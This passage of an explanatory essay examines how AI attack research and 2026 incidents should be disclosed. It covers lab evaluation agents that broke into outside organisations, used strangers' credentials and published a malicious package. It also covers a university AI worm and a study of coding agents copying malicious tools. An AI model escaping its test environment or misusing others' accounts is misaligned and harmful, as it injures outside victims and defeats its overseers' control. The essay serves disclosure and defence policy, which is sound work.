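But much of this advice is old, and many organisations haven't followed it. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry had been available for months before the worm spread. After its own incident in July, AISI mainly advised businesses to follow standard security practice. A private briefing is most useful if it gives officials a specific request, such as checking whether a hospital network is segmented, and time to act on it before publication. Delaying the paper achieves little if nobody intends to use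 the time.

Governments may also have an interest in attack. Canada's cyber defence centre belongs to the agency that conducts the country's foreign cyber operations, so a detailed briefing could help the agency with attack as well as defence. Researchers can reduce this risk by describing the worm's behaviour without sharing its code.

The Toronto team invited other governments to contact it. But a government that hadn't heard of the worm would learn about it only when the paper came out, and attackers could read the paper that same day. Researchers could warn more governments before publication by asking the first government they tell to pass the warning to its allies.

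### How quickly the victims heard

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Willison (2026) recounts that when the company disclosed it on 16 July, it knew an AI agent was involved but not which model. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took longer to explain the incident publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that in late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added a seven-point update to its earlier statement. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore explained more than OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, although OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report. OpenAI published its fuller account on 26 August.

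OpenAI's July update also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The company promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services, but didn't mention the people whose accounts the agents had used. Its August report calls one of the services "Organization 1". Withholding a victim's name is reasonable if the victim prefers it, but account holders also need to know that their accounts were used, because they may have reused the exposed password elsewhere.

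The August report also reveals that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face login tokens in May. A warning then might have prompted Hugging Face to search for more exposed tokens, but it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the tokens at the time.

Anthropic found its first three incidents on Friday 24 July, tried to contact the three affected organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. It also gave PyPI, the public registry where its model had published the malicious package, information for recognising the attack.

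That package had run on 15 outside systems, but in its July account Anthropic described notifying only the three organisations and PyPI. In September, Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties, including those in the fourth incident. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced the fourth incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

Anthropic later blamed its wish to disclose quickly for both the missed incident and its unsupported claims about what the models had believed. Contacting the victims early was still right, because they needed to change passwords and check their data, and they could do both without knowing what Claude had believed. A first notice can give the dates, the systems involved, the data taken and what the victims should do, and leave the model's motives for a later report.

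AISI discovered its incident while the runs were still in progress. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to Pinsent Masons. Before publishing its report, which Anthropic dates to 4 August, AISI contacted GitHub, the code-sharing platform the agents had used. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. These users needed to know that they might have been dealing with an AI agent using a false name, even if their computers were unharmed.

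Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google learned of this from Irregular in late July. Google says it notified the authorities and made sure the companies knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Incident | Intrusion or attack began | Developer or tester discovered its role | Victims heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
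| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI's agents on GitHub | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Google's Gemini | May | Late July | Google gave no date | 18 September |

Most of the known delay in telling victims came before anyone discovered the incidents. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic (in July) all began contacting victims within a week of discovery, but discovery took from three days to about seven months. Searching the logs sooner would have helped victims more than notifying them faster.

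Lowenstein Sandler points out that the organisation that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after an outside event. This fits Anthropic well, which began its search because OpenAI had made its own case public. But Hugging Face detected its attacker, so the firm overstates when it adds that the victims in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases failed to identify the activity.

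Private notices may be enough for the known victims, but a public statement can lead other laboratories to search their own records, as OpenAI's statement did, and find victims nobody knew about. This is the best answer to Google, which considered a public statement unnecessary because its model had caused no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian.

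### What Irregular left out

Anthropic told Irregular about the intrusions on 27 July, and Irregular informed the other AI companies before the end of the month. The public found out much more slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies disclosed the intrusions separately, with Google last.

Irregular published its account before Google had commented publicly, although it says it timed the account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. In the same post, Irregular says, more accurately, that it wanted to let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures.

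Irregular also says it made sure the affected parties were told about the incident, but doesn't say who contacted them or when. Its later statement in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) is equally vague. An evaluator can reasonably let its customers choose when to speak to the press, but victims shouldn't have to wait until then to find out, because they may still be using the passwords that were stolen from them.

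More seriously, Irregular's post omits the total number of victims. It gives only a rate of incidents, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and not the number of simulations run. That rate would mean fewer than ten incidents in 100,000 simulations, but could mean nearly 100 in a million.

The customers' accounts don't settle the number either. Anthropic counted three organisations in its July report and Google counted three in its statement, while OpenAI and Meta each described one. The total is eight if they were all different, but five if the same company appears in all four accounts. Neither total includes Anthropic's fourth incident.

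Irregular doesn't explain why it gave no total. Confidentiality might prevent it from naming customers or victims, but publishing a total wouldn't reveal any names. The company says its investigation is continuing, but it could still have published a provisional figure. After Google's case became public, Irregular's spokesperson, Josef Laor, told Bloomberg that the company had acted immediately and had fixed all known issues weeks earlier, but his statement didn't include the number of victims.

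### What the law requires

Data breach laws mostly put the duty to report on whoever is responsible for the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that organisation must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. US state laws generally require the business that owns the records to notify the people in them.

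A company that hasn't noticed a break-in can't meet these duties until somebody tells it. The laboratory whose agent took the records has no equally clear duty to tell the company, but it may have its own data protection duties if it keeps a copy.

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a stolen database wouldn't normally qualify. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is arguable whether the agents at OpenAI met that condition.

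From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is using a software flaw in their product. It is unclear whether an agent that escaped from a test would count as a malicious actor. The Act puts no matching duty on the researchers who found the flaw.

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies ask AI providers and evaluators to notify them of any incident that starts in a vendor's test environment and reaches the companies' systems. This could help a company that already buys from one of them, but a company attacked because its name matched a fictional one probably has no contract with the laboratory or the evaluator. The laboratory and the evaluator should therefore agree before the first run who will contact outside victims and how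 soon. They should also agree that either can contact victims without the other's permission.

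## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

Unlike a notice to a victim, a paper also reaches people who would like to repeat the attack on somebody else. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends separate decisions about releasing data, code and analysis plans, because a team that can't share records from a live company network may still be able to share its software. In AI attack research, the software is often the most dangerous part, so a team may decide to share its data and withhold its software.

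### What each part gives to whom

An attack study has at least eight parts that researchers can release separately. In the table, a replicator is a researcher who wants to repeat the experiment.

| Part | Use to a defender | Use to a replicator | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A reason to act | A claim to test | Knowledge that the attack works |
| Success rates | Which weaknesses to fix first | Figures to compare with | Which approaches are worth the effort |
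| Target network | A place to try out defences | The same test conditions | A practice range |
| Containment design | A model for their own tests | A safer way to repeat the work | Clues to the laboratory's weak points |
| Harness | Behaviour to look for | Usually essential | Much of the work of building an attacking agent |
| Prompts | Little | Often essential | Some saved effort |
| Attack code | Samples for testing detectors | Proof that a success was real | A ready-made attack |
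| Run logs | Traces to search for | Evidence behind each reported result | Often the prompts and attack code as well |

With conventional malware, criminals mainly want the attack code. An agent writes much of its attack code during the run, so its harness may be more useful to them than any single exploit. The Toronto worm relied on its harness to make up for a small model's poor memory and faulty code.

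A team that publishes full run transcripts may release prompts and exploits it meant to withhold, because the transcripts contain the agent's instructions, its commands and the code it wrote. If the agent escaped the testbed, the logs may also contain strangers' passwords. Numbers taken from the logs are much safer to publish. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting open-weight models from people who strip out their safety training, includes verdicts, counts and scores in its release plan, so readers can recompute the statistics without seeing any harmful text.

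A released part can also become more dangerous as models improve. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a reported 16- to 25-fold improvement in the success rate of cochise, a hacking agent, with models released from around November 2025. A harness that looks fairly harmless with today's model may be a serious tool with next year's, and nobody can recall the copies. But better models may also need less help from a harness, so a good reason to withhold one now may not last.

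### What the Toronto team held back

Guan and colleagues published their finding, the success rates, most of FakeCorp's design and a long account of the containment. They withheld the code, the raw data, the model's name and much of the harness. Papernot said in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that the team shared the work only after scrutinizing it carefully to remove anything that could help attackers.

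For each detail, Guan and colleagues considered how much removing it would limit other researchers' understanding of the threat. Some details, such as the names of the laboratory's host computers, were easy to cut. Deciding what to publish about the harness was harder, because the team's main scientific claim is that a good harness can make a small model dangerous. The paper describes the harness's general design and the problems it solved, but leaves out several components and most of the working details.

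Withholding the model's name is the most doubtful omission. Guan and colleagues list it among the specifics that could materially help an attacker, but an attacker could try the leading open-weight models that fit on the GPU described in the paper, probably in days or weeks. The omission hinders readers more, because they can't check that three of the flaws became public after the model's training ended, or run the same model without the harness to measure how much the harness added.

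Part of the raw data could also have been published, such as a file with one line per attempt giving the machine, the result and the time. Readers might then be able to see why the paper's totals include both 954 and 996 attempts. An attacker would learn very little from the file beyond what is already in the published averages.

The team promised to release the FakeCorp test environment "upon publication", but its June 2026 preprint describes the paper as still under peer review, so the release was still to come. The access scheme was also unfinished, as the team's website says it is working with the university to establish a vetting process. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that this process already existed, but the team's own wording is better evidence.

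Withholding the test environment until formal publication leaves defenders with a warning but no shared network on which to test their defences. The environment is one of the safest useful parts of the study to release, and its release doesn't depend on a journal accepting the paper. The team may reasonably have wanted reviewers to check it first, but they could have released a provisional version with the preprint.

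A deliberately vulnerable network still needs some care before release. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a study in which Rani and Rossow examined 509 software and data packages from leading security conferences and found insecure code in many of them. The recommended precautions include fixing the versions of supporting software, documenting network behaviour, and removing passwords and permissive settings. FakeCorp must keep its weak passwords because they are part of the test, so its release should instead include a check that stops the network from starting if any machine can reach the Internet.

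### Harmless stand-ins

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose a more open release for *EVOMAL*, their study of coding agents that write small tools for themselves and keep them in a shared library. An agent that reads a malicious tool may copy its harmful code into a new tool, so the infection can continue after somebody deletes the original.

Wu and colleagues plan to publish the mechanism, the experimental software, the results for each task and harmless stand-ins for the malware. The ransomware stand-in, for example, changes at most five dummy files in a temporary folder, and the password-theft stand-in sends invented passwords to a server on the same machine. The team withholds full working versions from the public, but peer reviewers can read the restricted code through the conference's submission system.

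A stand-in works about as well as real malware for their question, which is whether an agent copies the harmful code. It would be much less useful for the Toronto worm, because the experiment tested its ability to break into machines and spread. A version without those abilities would be safe to release but couldn't reproduce the result.

Wu and colleagues also plan to release several defences, including a short warning that the operator adds to the agent's instructions. Agents without the warning copied the malicious code in 20.3–41.8% of the main tasks, depending on the model. The rate was at most 6.7% in every reported test that used the warning. The team set no embargo period, during which only selected people would have known of the problem, because the weakness is common to a whole class of agents and no single company could fix it.

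That reasoning is only partly convincing. The developers of the most widely used coding agents could have added the warning if they had received it a few weeks early. Publishing the defence with the attack is better than publishing the attack alone, but every operator then has to hear about the defence and install it while attackers read the same paper. The defence may also weaken once attackers know its exact wording, and Wu and colleagues haven't tested an attack optimised against that text.

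Comments in the planned release describe what the full malware would do. Publishing such descriptions instead of the full code is less of a safeguard than it once was, because a capable coding model can often turn them into a program. Releasing a finished program without its source code has a similar weakness, because language models can help convert such programs back into readable code, as Happe and colleagues point out.

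### The prompts withheld in 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang reported that an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given the public description of each. The other models they tested exploited none. The agent needed only 91 lines of code. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the agent's prompt, so they left it out of the paper and offered it on request.

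Later work confirmed that agents could exploit published flaws but didn't reproduce the 87%. The best agent exploited up to 13% of the 40 serious web application flaws in CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark whose developers included some of the same researchers. The two studies used different flaws and agents, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one. But readers without the 2024 agent's prompt couldn't run that agent on the newer flaws to learn how much of the difference came from the agent and the test respectively.

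Withholding the prompt in 2024 made the team's result harder to check and probably delayed a competent attacker only briefly, though nobody knows what would have happened if the team had published it. Happe and colleagues report that agents using reasoning models, which became available at the beginning of 2025, could match junior penetration testers. An attacker who can use such an agent can probably write a decent prompt.

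### What withholding costs

Peer reviewers can't properly check an attack they can't run. They can judge whether the statistics are consistent and the conclusions reasonable, but they have to trust that the program did what the paper describes. The Toronto statement restricts the worm's code to the research team and mentions no exception for peer reviewers. Wu and colleagues' arrangement is better for reviewers, although a conference's submission system may be a poor place to store code as dangerous as a working worm.

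Reviewers could test a claim about an agent's hacking ability without receiving its code. Somebody outside the team could build a few new machines with flaws the team hasn't seen and bring them to the laboratory. The team would run the agent against them, and the outsider would check which ones it had broken into. This would show whether the agent works on targets its designers didn't prepare for. It wouldn't explain why the agent works, and a few machines aren't enough to confirm a precise success rate.

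A team can also publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld file, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. An approved reader can then check that the copy they receive is the one used in the experiment. *Fool's Gold* plans to publish fingerprints for its data files and attack specifications. Fingerprints don't help readers without access, and *Fool's Gold* acknowledges that nobody can reproduce its exact training runs from the public code alone.

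Withholding also excludes many defenders. A large security company can probably get a meeting with the Toronto team, but a hospital's two-person IT department or a researcher at a little-known university may have no way to show that they deserve access. Guan and colleagues describe the worm's regular traces in their paper, so any defender can look for them. The team could help more by releasing records of which test machines contacted which, when, and how much data they sent. These records would help defenders build detectors and wouldn't include the contents of the attacks.

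### How vetted access works

Giving vetted researchers access to the code is a compromise between publishing it and withholding it. Guan and colleagues say qualified researchers will be able to request the worm for defensive work, subject to vetting and usage agreements. They don't specify in their statement who will vet applicants or what the agreements will require.

The US National Institutes of Health uses a comparable system for sensitive genetic data. An applicant describes the planned research, and an official at the applicant's institution co-signs the request. A committee of government staff decides whether the plan fits the conditions on using the data. Approved researchers promise not to pass the data on or try to identify the people in it, and must renew their access regularly.

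A committee that reviews requests for attack code would need somebody who understands the attack and somebody from the host institution's security office. At least one member should be independent of the authors, who might otherwise favour friends or turn away critics. The committee should confirm the applicant's identity and employer and ask what the applicant needs to learn that the public parts of the study can't answer. It should also inspect the applicant's laboratory, because a well-meaning researcher can have a badly isolated network. Results from the outbound test that a team runs on its own machines would also be useful evidence of isolation.

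The agreement should name everyone who may use the code, forbid further copying, require an immediate report of any loss and set a date for deletion. It can let the provider remove attack details from a resulting paper, but it shouldn't let the provider block a conclusion it dislikes. The applicant's employer should sign as well, because it can discipline staff and pay damages. Even under a strict agreement, a copy that somebody has posted online can't be recovered.

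The host also has to decide where the code will run. Encryption protects a copy only in transit, because the recipient has to decrypt it to use it. Researchers could instead log in to the host's testbed and run the code there, much as DETER's users worked remotely. For some questions, they don't need to see the code. For example, an antivirus company could send its detection program to the host, which could run it against the worm and return the results. This gives the company less freedom to experiment, but the worm stays with the host.

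A university may struggle to run such a scheme for long. Students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the practical work, then leave when their degrees or contracts end. The Android Malware Genome Project at North Carolina State University shared more than 1,200 samples of phone malware with researchers whose identities it had checked. Its team stopped sharing them in December 2015, citing limited resources and the fact that the students involved had graduated.

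Applications from other countries create extra legal work. As Happe and colleagues explain, the EU's 2021 export rules and an international agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement cover intrusion software. Countries narrowed the Wassenaar controls after security researchers protested, but a university may still need legal advice before giving a working worm to a foreign laboratory. It may also struggle to discover that an applicant with a genuine academic post works for an intelligence service.

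Papernot argues that universities already follow strict ethical and security guidelines, and that their independence makes them a natural place to test powerful AI systems (Bresge, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). This is a good argument for letting universities run experiments, but most have little experience of guarding a worm for years while giving outside researchers access to it. University scientists could judge the research plans while a specialist security body, preferably outside government, checks identities and keeps the code.

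### Shared rules for redaction and containment

Guan and colleagues propose common criteria for deciding which technical details to withhold, and suggest drawing on biosecurity and coordinated disclosure. At present, each team largely decides for itself, so one team may publish a component that another has withheld. Reviewers also have no agreed way to tell a prudent omission from one that hides a weak result.

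A good disclosure rule would require authors to list what they withheld, explain how each item would help an attacker, and say which claims readers can no longer check. Reviewers could then challenge particular cuts, and the authors could set a date for reconsidering them. This would work better than a fixed list of forbidden details, which would quickly go out of date and could encourage cautious reviewers to demand every cut on it, even when the information is already easy to find.

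Happe and colleagues consider a general test under which developers should withhold a tool if it aids misuse significantly more than defence. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure either effect well before release. They also acknowledge that some ethical traditions favour restricted use and others open release. Common rules would make each team's choice easier to see, though they wouldn't settle that disagreement.

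The comparison with biosecurity has limits. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while an existing language model costs very little to start using. A criminal with a dangerous biological protocol still needs equipment and skill, but may need only a computer to use working attack software. Redaction rules should therefore be strictest for software that is ready to run. Explanations need less protection, although a capable coding model reduces this difference by helping to turn them into working software.

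The Toronto team's other proposal, a separate peer review of the containment, has fewer drawbacks, provided the review takes place before the first run. Research funders could require this as a condition of the grant.

Publishing the containment design is useful even after the experiment, because outsiders can suggest improvements. A laboratory that still uses the design should fix known gaps and remove real addresses and names before publishing it. The design may end up in the training data of a model the laboratory later has to contain, so the containment should hold even if the model knows how it works.

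### A release decision for an invented study

Suppose a university team tests whether an open-weight model can get from a receptionist's computer to the patient database in a simulated hospital. The network has 12 machines, the patients are invented, and the agent can't copy itself. The model reaches the database in 14 of 40 runs with the team's own harness and in 3 of 40 with a plain public one. During the runs, the agent also finds a flaw the team didn't plant, in a real appointment program.

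When a team finds a flaw in a program, it first reports the flaw to the maintainer and removes every trace of it from the material it plans to publish. It adds the details once the flaw is repaired or the disclosure deadline passes.

The team publishes the finding because hospitals can act on it by separating reception computers from patient databases. It also publishes the model's name, both success rates and one line of results for each run. With 14 successes in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 50%, so the 35% success rate is a rough estimate.

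The success rate rose from 7.5% with the plain harness to 35% with the team's harness, and this increase is a useful measure of how much the team's harness might help an attacker. The team therefore leaves its harness out of the public release and offers it through vetted access. If the plain harness had succeeded in 13 of the 40 runs (32.5%), withholding the team's version would have provided very little protection, and publishing it would have been the better choice.

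The team publishes the part of each prompt that sets the task and its limits, because readers need it to judge whether the agent went out of scope. The team withholds the hacking advice in the rest of the prompt, along with the harness.

The target network is safe to release with the invented records, fixed software versions and a check at start-up that it has no route to the Internet. The team leaves out the faulty appointment program until hospitals have had time to update it. The team also publishes the containment design, without the laboratory's addresses.

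The team doesn't publish the agent's attack code. The planted flaws were already public, so defenders can test for them without it. The team keeps an encrypted copy for a year in case somebody questions the results, publishes the file's fingerprint and then deletes the code. Full transcripts contain the code and the hacking advice, so only vetted researchers can read them, and only on the team's machines. The team deletes the transcripts on the same date as the code. It publishes the records of which machines contacted which.

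Before publication, an outside researcher adds two unfamiliar machines to the network and watches the agent attack them. The team also sets a date, one year later, to repeat the comparison between its own harness and the plain one, using the best open-weight model then available. If the plain harness does nearly as well, the team can publish its own.

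## Does publishing attack research increase attacks?

The invented hospital team published its finding because hospitals could act on it, but criminals could too, and the team couldn't know beforehand who would be quicker. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing increases attacks, and they have measured some of the effects. Most of those measurements concern single flaws that a patch can fix, so they are a poor guide to a program like the Toronto worm.

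### The case for publishing

If a researcher doesn't publish an attack, it stays hidden only from people who wouldn't have found it themselves. Skilled criminals and intelligence services constantly look for new attacks, while most defenders don't have the staff to do so. Withholding the research may therefore leave defenders knowing less than their most dangerous opponents.

Defenders also need proof before they spend money. Dividing a hospital network is expensive and disruptive, and a manager choosing between that and a new scanner will reasonably ask whether anyone has carried out the attack. Software companies have sometimes asked for proof with less reason. In the 1990s, the hacker group L0pht quoted Microsoft on its website as calling a flaw theoretical, and boasted below the quote that L0pht made the theoretical practical.

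The threat of publication also puts pressure on vendors. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) recounts that slow repairs led researchers in the 1990s to set up public mailing lists where they posted flaws in full. Some repairs remained slow, and one Microsoft flaw in Ozment's data went unpatched for 758 days. The paper also summarises a study by Arora and others, which found that immediate publication makes vendors more likely to patch, and to patch faster, but also increases attacks.

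There is less evidence that embarrassment makes vendors write better software in the first place. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla wrote that he knew of no good data showing this effect and had heard some anecdotes against it.

### The case for restraint

Working attack code saves attackers labour, and many people who couldn't have written it can run it. Browne and colleagues, whose study Rescorla cites, found that break-ins stay fairly rare while only a description of a flaw is public, then rise sharply once attackers have tools to exploit it.

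This matters more because many people are slow to install patches. Rescorla points to research showing that large numbers of machines stay vulnerable for months after a flaw becomes public. Those machines rarely belong to the people who publish the code.

A paper can help attackers even if it contains no code. A criminal group deciding whether to spend six months building an AI-driven worm has to consider that small models may not be capable enough. The Toronto paper removes much of that doubt by showing that a model running on a single GPU is enough. The team couldn't redact this, because it is the main finding.

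Publication is also irreversible, whereas a team that withholds something can still release it later. This is a reason to wait when the effects of publishing are unclear, unless the delay leaves people exposed to an attack they could have prevented.

### Comparing what each side gains

Both cases are sound but incomplete, so the answer depends on the particular research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for comparing how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. The comparison depends on whether each side would have had the knowledge anyway, whether each side could use it, how many people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

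Published research most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence service that already has its own worm learns little from the Toronto paper, and so does somebody who can't set up a language model. A criminal gang with a few competent programmers could learn a lot.

The framework gives different answers for a flaw in one web server program and for an AI-driven worm.

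| Question | Patchable flaw | AI-driven worm |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have known anyway? | Perhaps, if they search the same program | Probably in time, since the models are free |
| Can attackers use the publication? | Easily, if it includes an exploit | With some work, if it omits the harness |
| Who can work on a solution? | Mainly the program's developers | Many vendors, network owners and security companies |
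| Does a good solution exist? | Usually, a patch | Several partial ones, such as divided networks |
| How fast can the solution spread? | Days to months | Probably years |

One team writes a patch for the web server and everybody else installs it. Publishing the flaw together with the patch gives defenders almost everything they need. A few organisations will patch too late, but they would have been vulnerable to anyone who found the flaw independently.

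Patching one program closes only one of the worm's routes, and the others differ between companies. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks, checking identity at every request and removing unneeded software, all of which take more work than a patch. Attackers who read the paper may therefore be ready well before most defenders.

Slow defences are a reason to warn defenders early, not only a reason to keep the finding secret, because an organisation that needs three years to rebuild its network has to start three years before the attack. The framework supports an early warning about the finding but much more caution about releasing the harness, which helps attackers immediately and gives most defenders little they can install.

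Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that publishing AI research favours defence, as disclosing software flaws often does. AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about openness from computer security, where a patch usually exists. The Toronto worm belongs to both fields, so the researchers who built it can't simply rely on either field's customs on disclosure.

### Rescorla's doubt

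Rescorla questioned the custom even for ordinary flaws. His argument, first presented in 2004, starts with a researcher who discovers a flaw that nobody else seems to know about.

If the researcher discloses it, attackers read the announcement and break into machines whose owners haven't patched. Call the cost of these break-ins *C_pub*. If the researcher says nothing, there may be no break-ins at all. But a criminal may find the flaw independently, with probability *p*, and exploit it secretly at a cost of *C_priv* before somebody notices and makes it public. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

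*p* × (*C_priv* + *C_pub*) > *C_pub*.

For example, if secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, disclosure reduces expected harm only if the chance that criminals would have found the flaw themselves is more than two-thirds.

Rescorla then tried to estimate *p*. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, the rate of discovery in each program should fall over time, and two people would often find the same flaw. He examined 1,391 flaws from a US government database and found little sign of this. In the case most favourable to disclosure, half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with a supply so large that it barely shrank, which would put *p* close to zero.

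Even if criminals eventually find every flaw, a later break-in is better than an earlier one. Rescorla therefore discounted future costs by 3% to 12% a year, as economists commonly do. Under his exponential model, disclosure was worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal would cost society at least 12% more than disclosure by a researcher at the 3% discount rate, or at least 52% more at the 12% rate. He thought such large differences unlikely, because attackers who use a secret flaw widely tend to get noticed.

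### Replies to Rescorla

Within weeks, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list that researchers and criminals tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied the question enough. In another exchange with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein argued that the real benefit comes later, when security researchers learn from a collection of mistakes and work out how to prevent that whole class of mistake.

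Ozment counted 182 flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited an outside finder. At least two people had independently found 14 of these, or 7.7%. The true figure is probably higher, because he could count a second discovery only if it came while Microsoft was still preparing the patch and the second finder reported it.

A 7.7% chance of rediscovery disproves the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but under Rescorla's formula it justifies disclosure only if secret attacks do at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. Disclosure is easier to justify over a longer period because the chance of rediscovery grows.

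Later estimates of that growth vary widely. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) gives a figure of 5.7% a year from the research organisation RAND. The Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) puts the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. If either rate held steady for three years, and every rediscovery were by a criminal, *p* would be about 16% on RAND's figure, and secret attacks would have to cost more than five times as much as public ones. On the Belfer Center's figures, *p* would be about 39% to 49%, and secret attacks would have to cost only 1 to 1.6 times as much.

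RAND also found that secret exploits last 6.9 years on average, while Rescorla had relied on a claim that flaws leak out after about a month. A secret exploit that lasts for years could do far more harm than he assumed, although a careful spy may use it against only a few targets.

AI probably weakens Rescorla's argument further. Ozment suggested that people find the same flaws partly because they use the same tools. Now thousands of people can search the same program with the same model, so a flaw that one of them finds in an afternoon is unlikely to stay secret for long.

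Rescorla also limited his claim to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research into new classes of flaw might well be worthwhile, and the same could be true of research into a new kind of worm. His formula is still useful for the Toronto decision, because it depends on how likely somebody else was to build such a worm and how much harm they would do by using it before defenders knew it was possible.

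### What attackers did after disclosure

Applying the formula requires real attack rates, which are hard to get because victims miss many attacks and don't report others. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) avoided this problem by using honeypots. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so almost any traffic that reaches one is suspicious.

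They took traffic recorded by 14 honeypots over nine periods, totalling 58 days, between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched it for signs of attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from the database Rescorla had used. At the start, 210 of the flaws had patches, 80 were public without a patch and 38 were still secret. Because researchers had saved the traffic, the team could look back for attacks on flaws that nobody had announced at the time.

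On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. This may be because vendors are quicker to repair flaws in popular software, which attackers would have targeted anyway, rather than because patches cause attacks.

The results changed when Arora and colleagues accounted for the time since each announcement. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication, then fell quickly. A patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks at first, but they slowly rose again. A patch for a secret flaw caused a sudden increase in attacks, followed by a gradual decline. This pattern suggests that attackers learn from patches, then lose interest as people install them.

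This is better evidence than a simple average because it follows the same flaws over time, but it doesn't settle Rescorla's question. All 328 flaws eventually became public, so the study couldn't show what happens to a flaw that nobody ever announces. The number of secret flaws also fell from 38 to five by the last period, which left few cases to study. The honeypots counted attempts rather than successful break-ins, and attempts may rise after a patch while the harm falls, because more machines are protected.

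*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with those they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought attacks earlier, spread them to more of the possible targets and increased the risk of a first attack, but it didn't change the total number of attacks.

The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because more machines are unpatched in the first week than in the tenth. The effect was also greater when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. AI systems that produce hundreds of reports may make such periods much more common.

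It is harder to say how much of the difference full disclosure caused. Researchers choose how to disclose a flaw, and some publish in full because a vendor has ignored them. The flaws they publish in full may be more dangerous to begin with.

Economists have also modelled the best disclosure policy. Arora, Telang and Xu, whose model Ozment summarises, found that neither immediate disclosure nor permanent secrecy is best, and that a deadline should be shorter than the vendor would like. In another model, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, no policy can guarantee that every vendor releases a patch when a flaw affects several of them. Patches from every vendor are even less likely when a worm exploits dozens of different products.

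### What happens when the code is public

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) found that only about 4% of flaws with a CVE had public exploit code within a year. Attackers are much more likely to use these flaws than the rest, but that alone doesn't show that publishing the code increases attacks.

Published exploit code may well help attackers. But researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which attackers also prefer, and sometimes a researcher publishes an exploit after studying an attack. Each of these would produce a correlation between published exploits and attacks, although withholding the code would prevent only the attacks that depended on it.

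Dates can show that publication didn't cause some attacks. In 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, learned of 884 that it hadn't previously known attackers were using. Attackers had begun exploiting about 29% of them by the day the CVE appeared. The CVE announcement can't have caused those first attacks, though it may have brought in more attackers later. For the remaining 71%, the dates alone don't show whether publication made any difference.

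A stronger test would compare attacks before and after an exploit was released on a date that didn't depend on attackers' activity, such as the date of a conference talk scheduled months ahead. It would also track attacks on similar flaws with no public exploit, for comparison.

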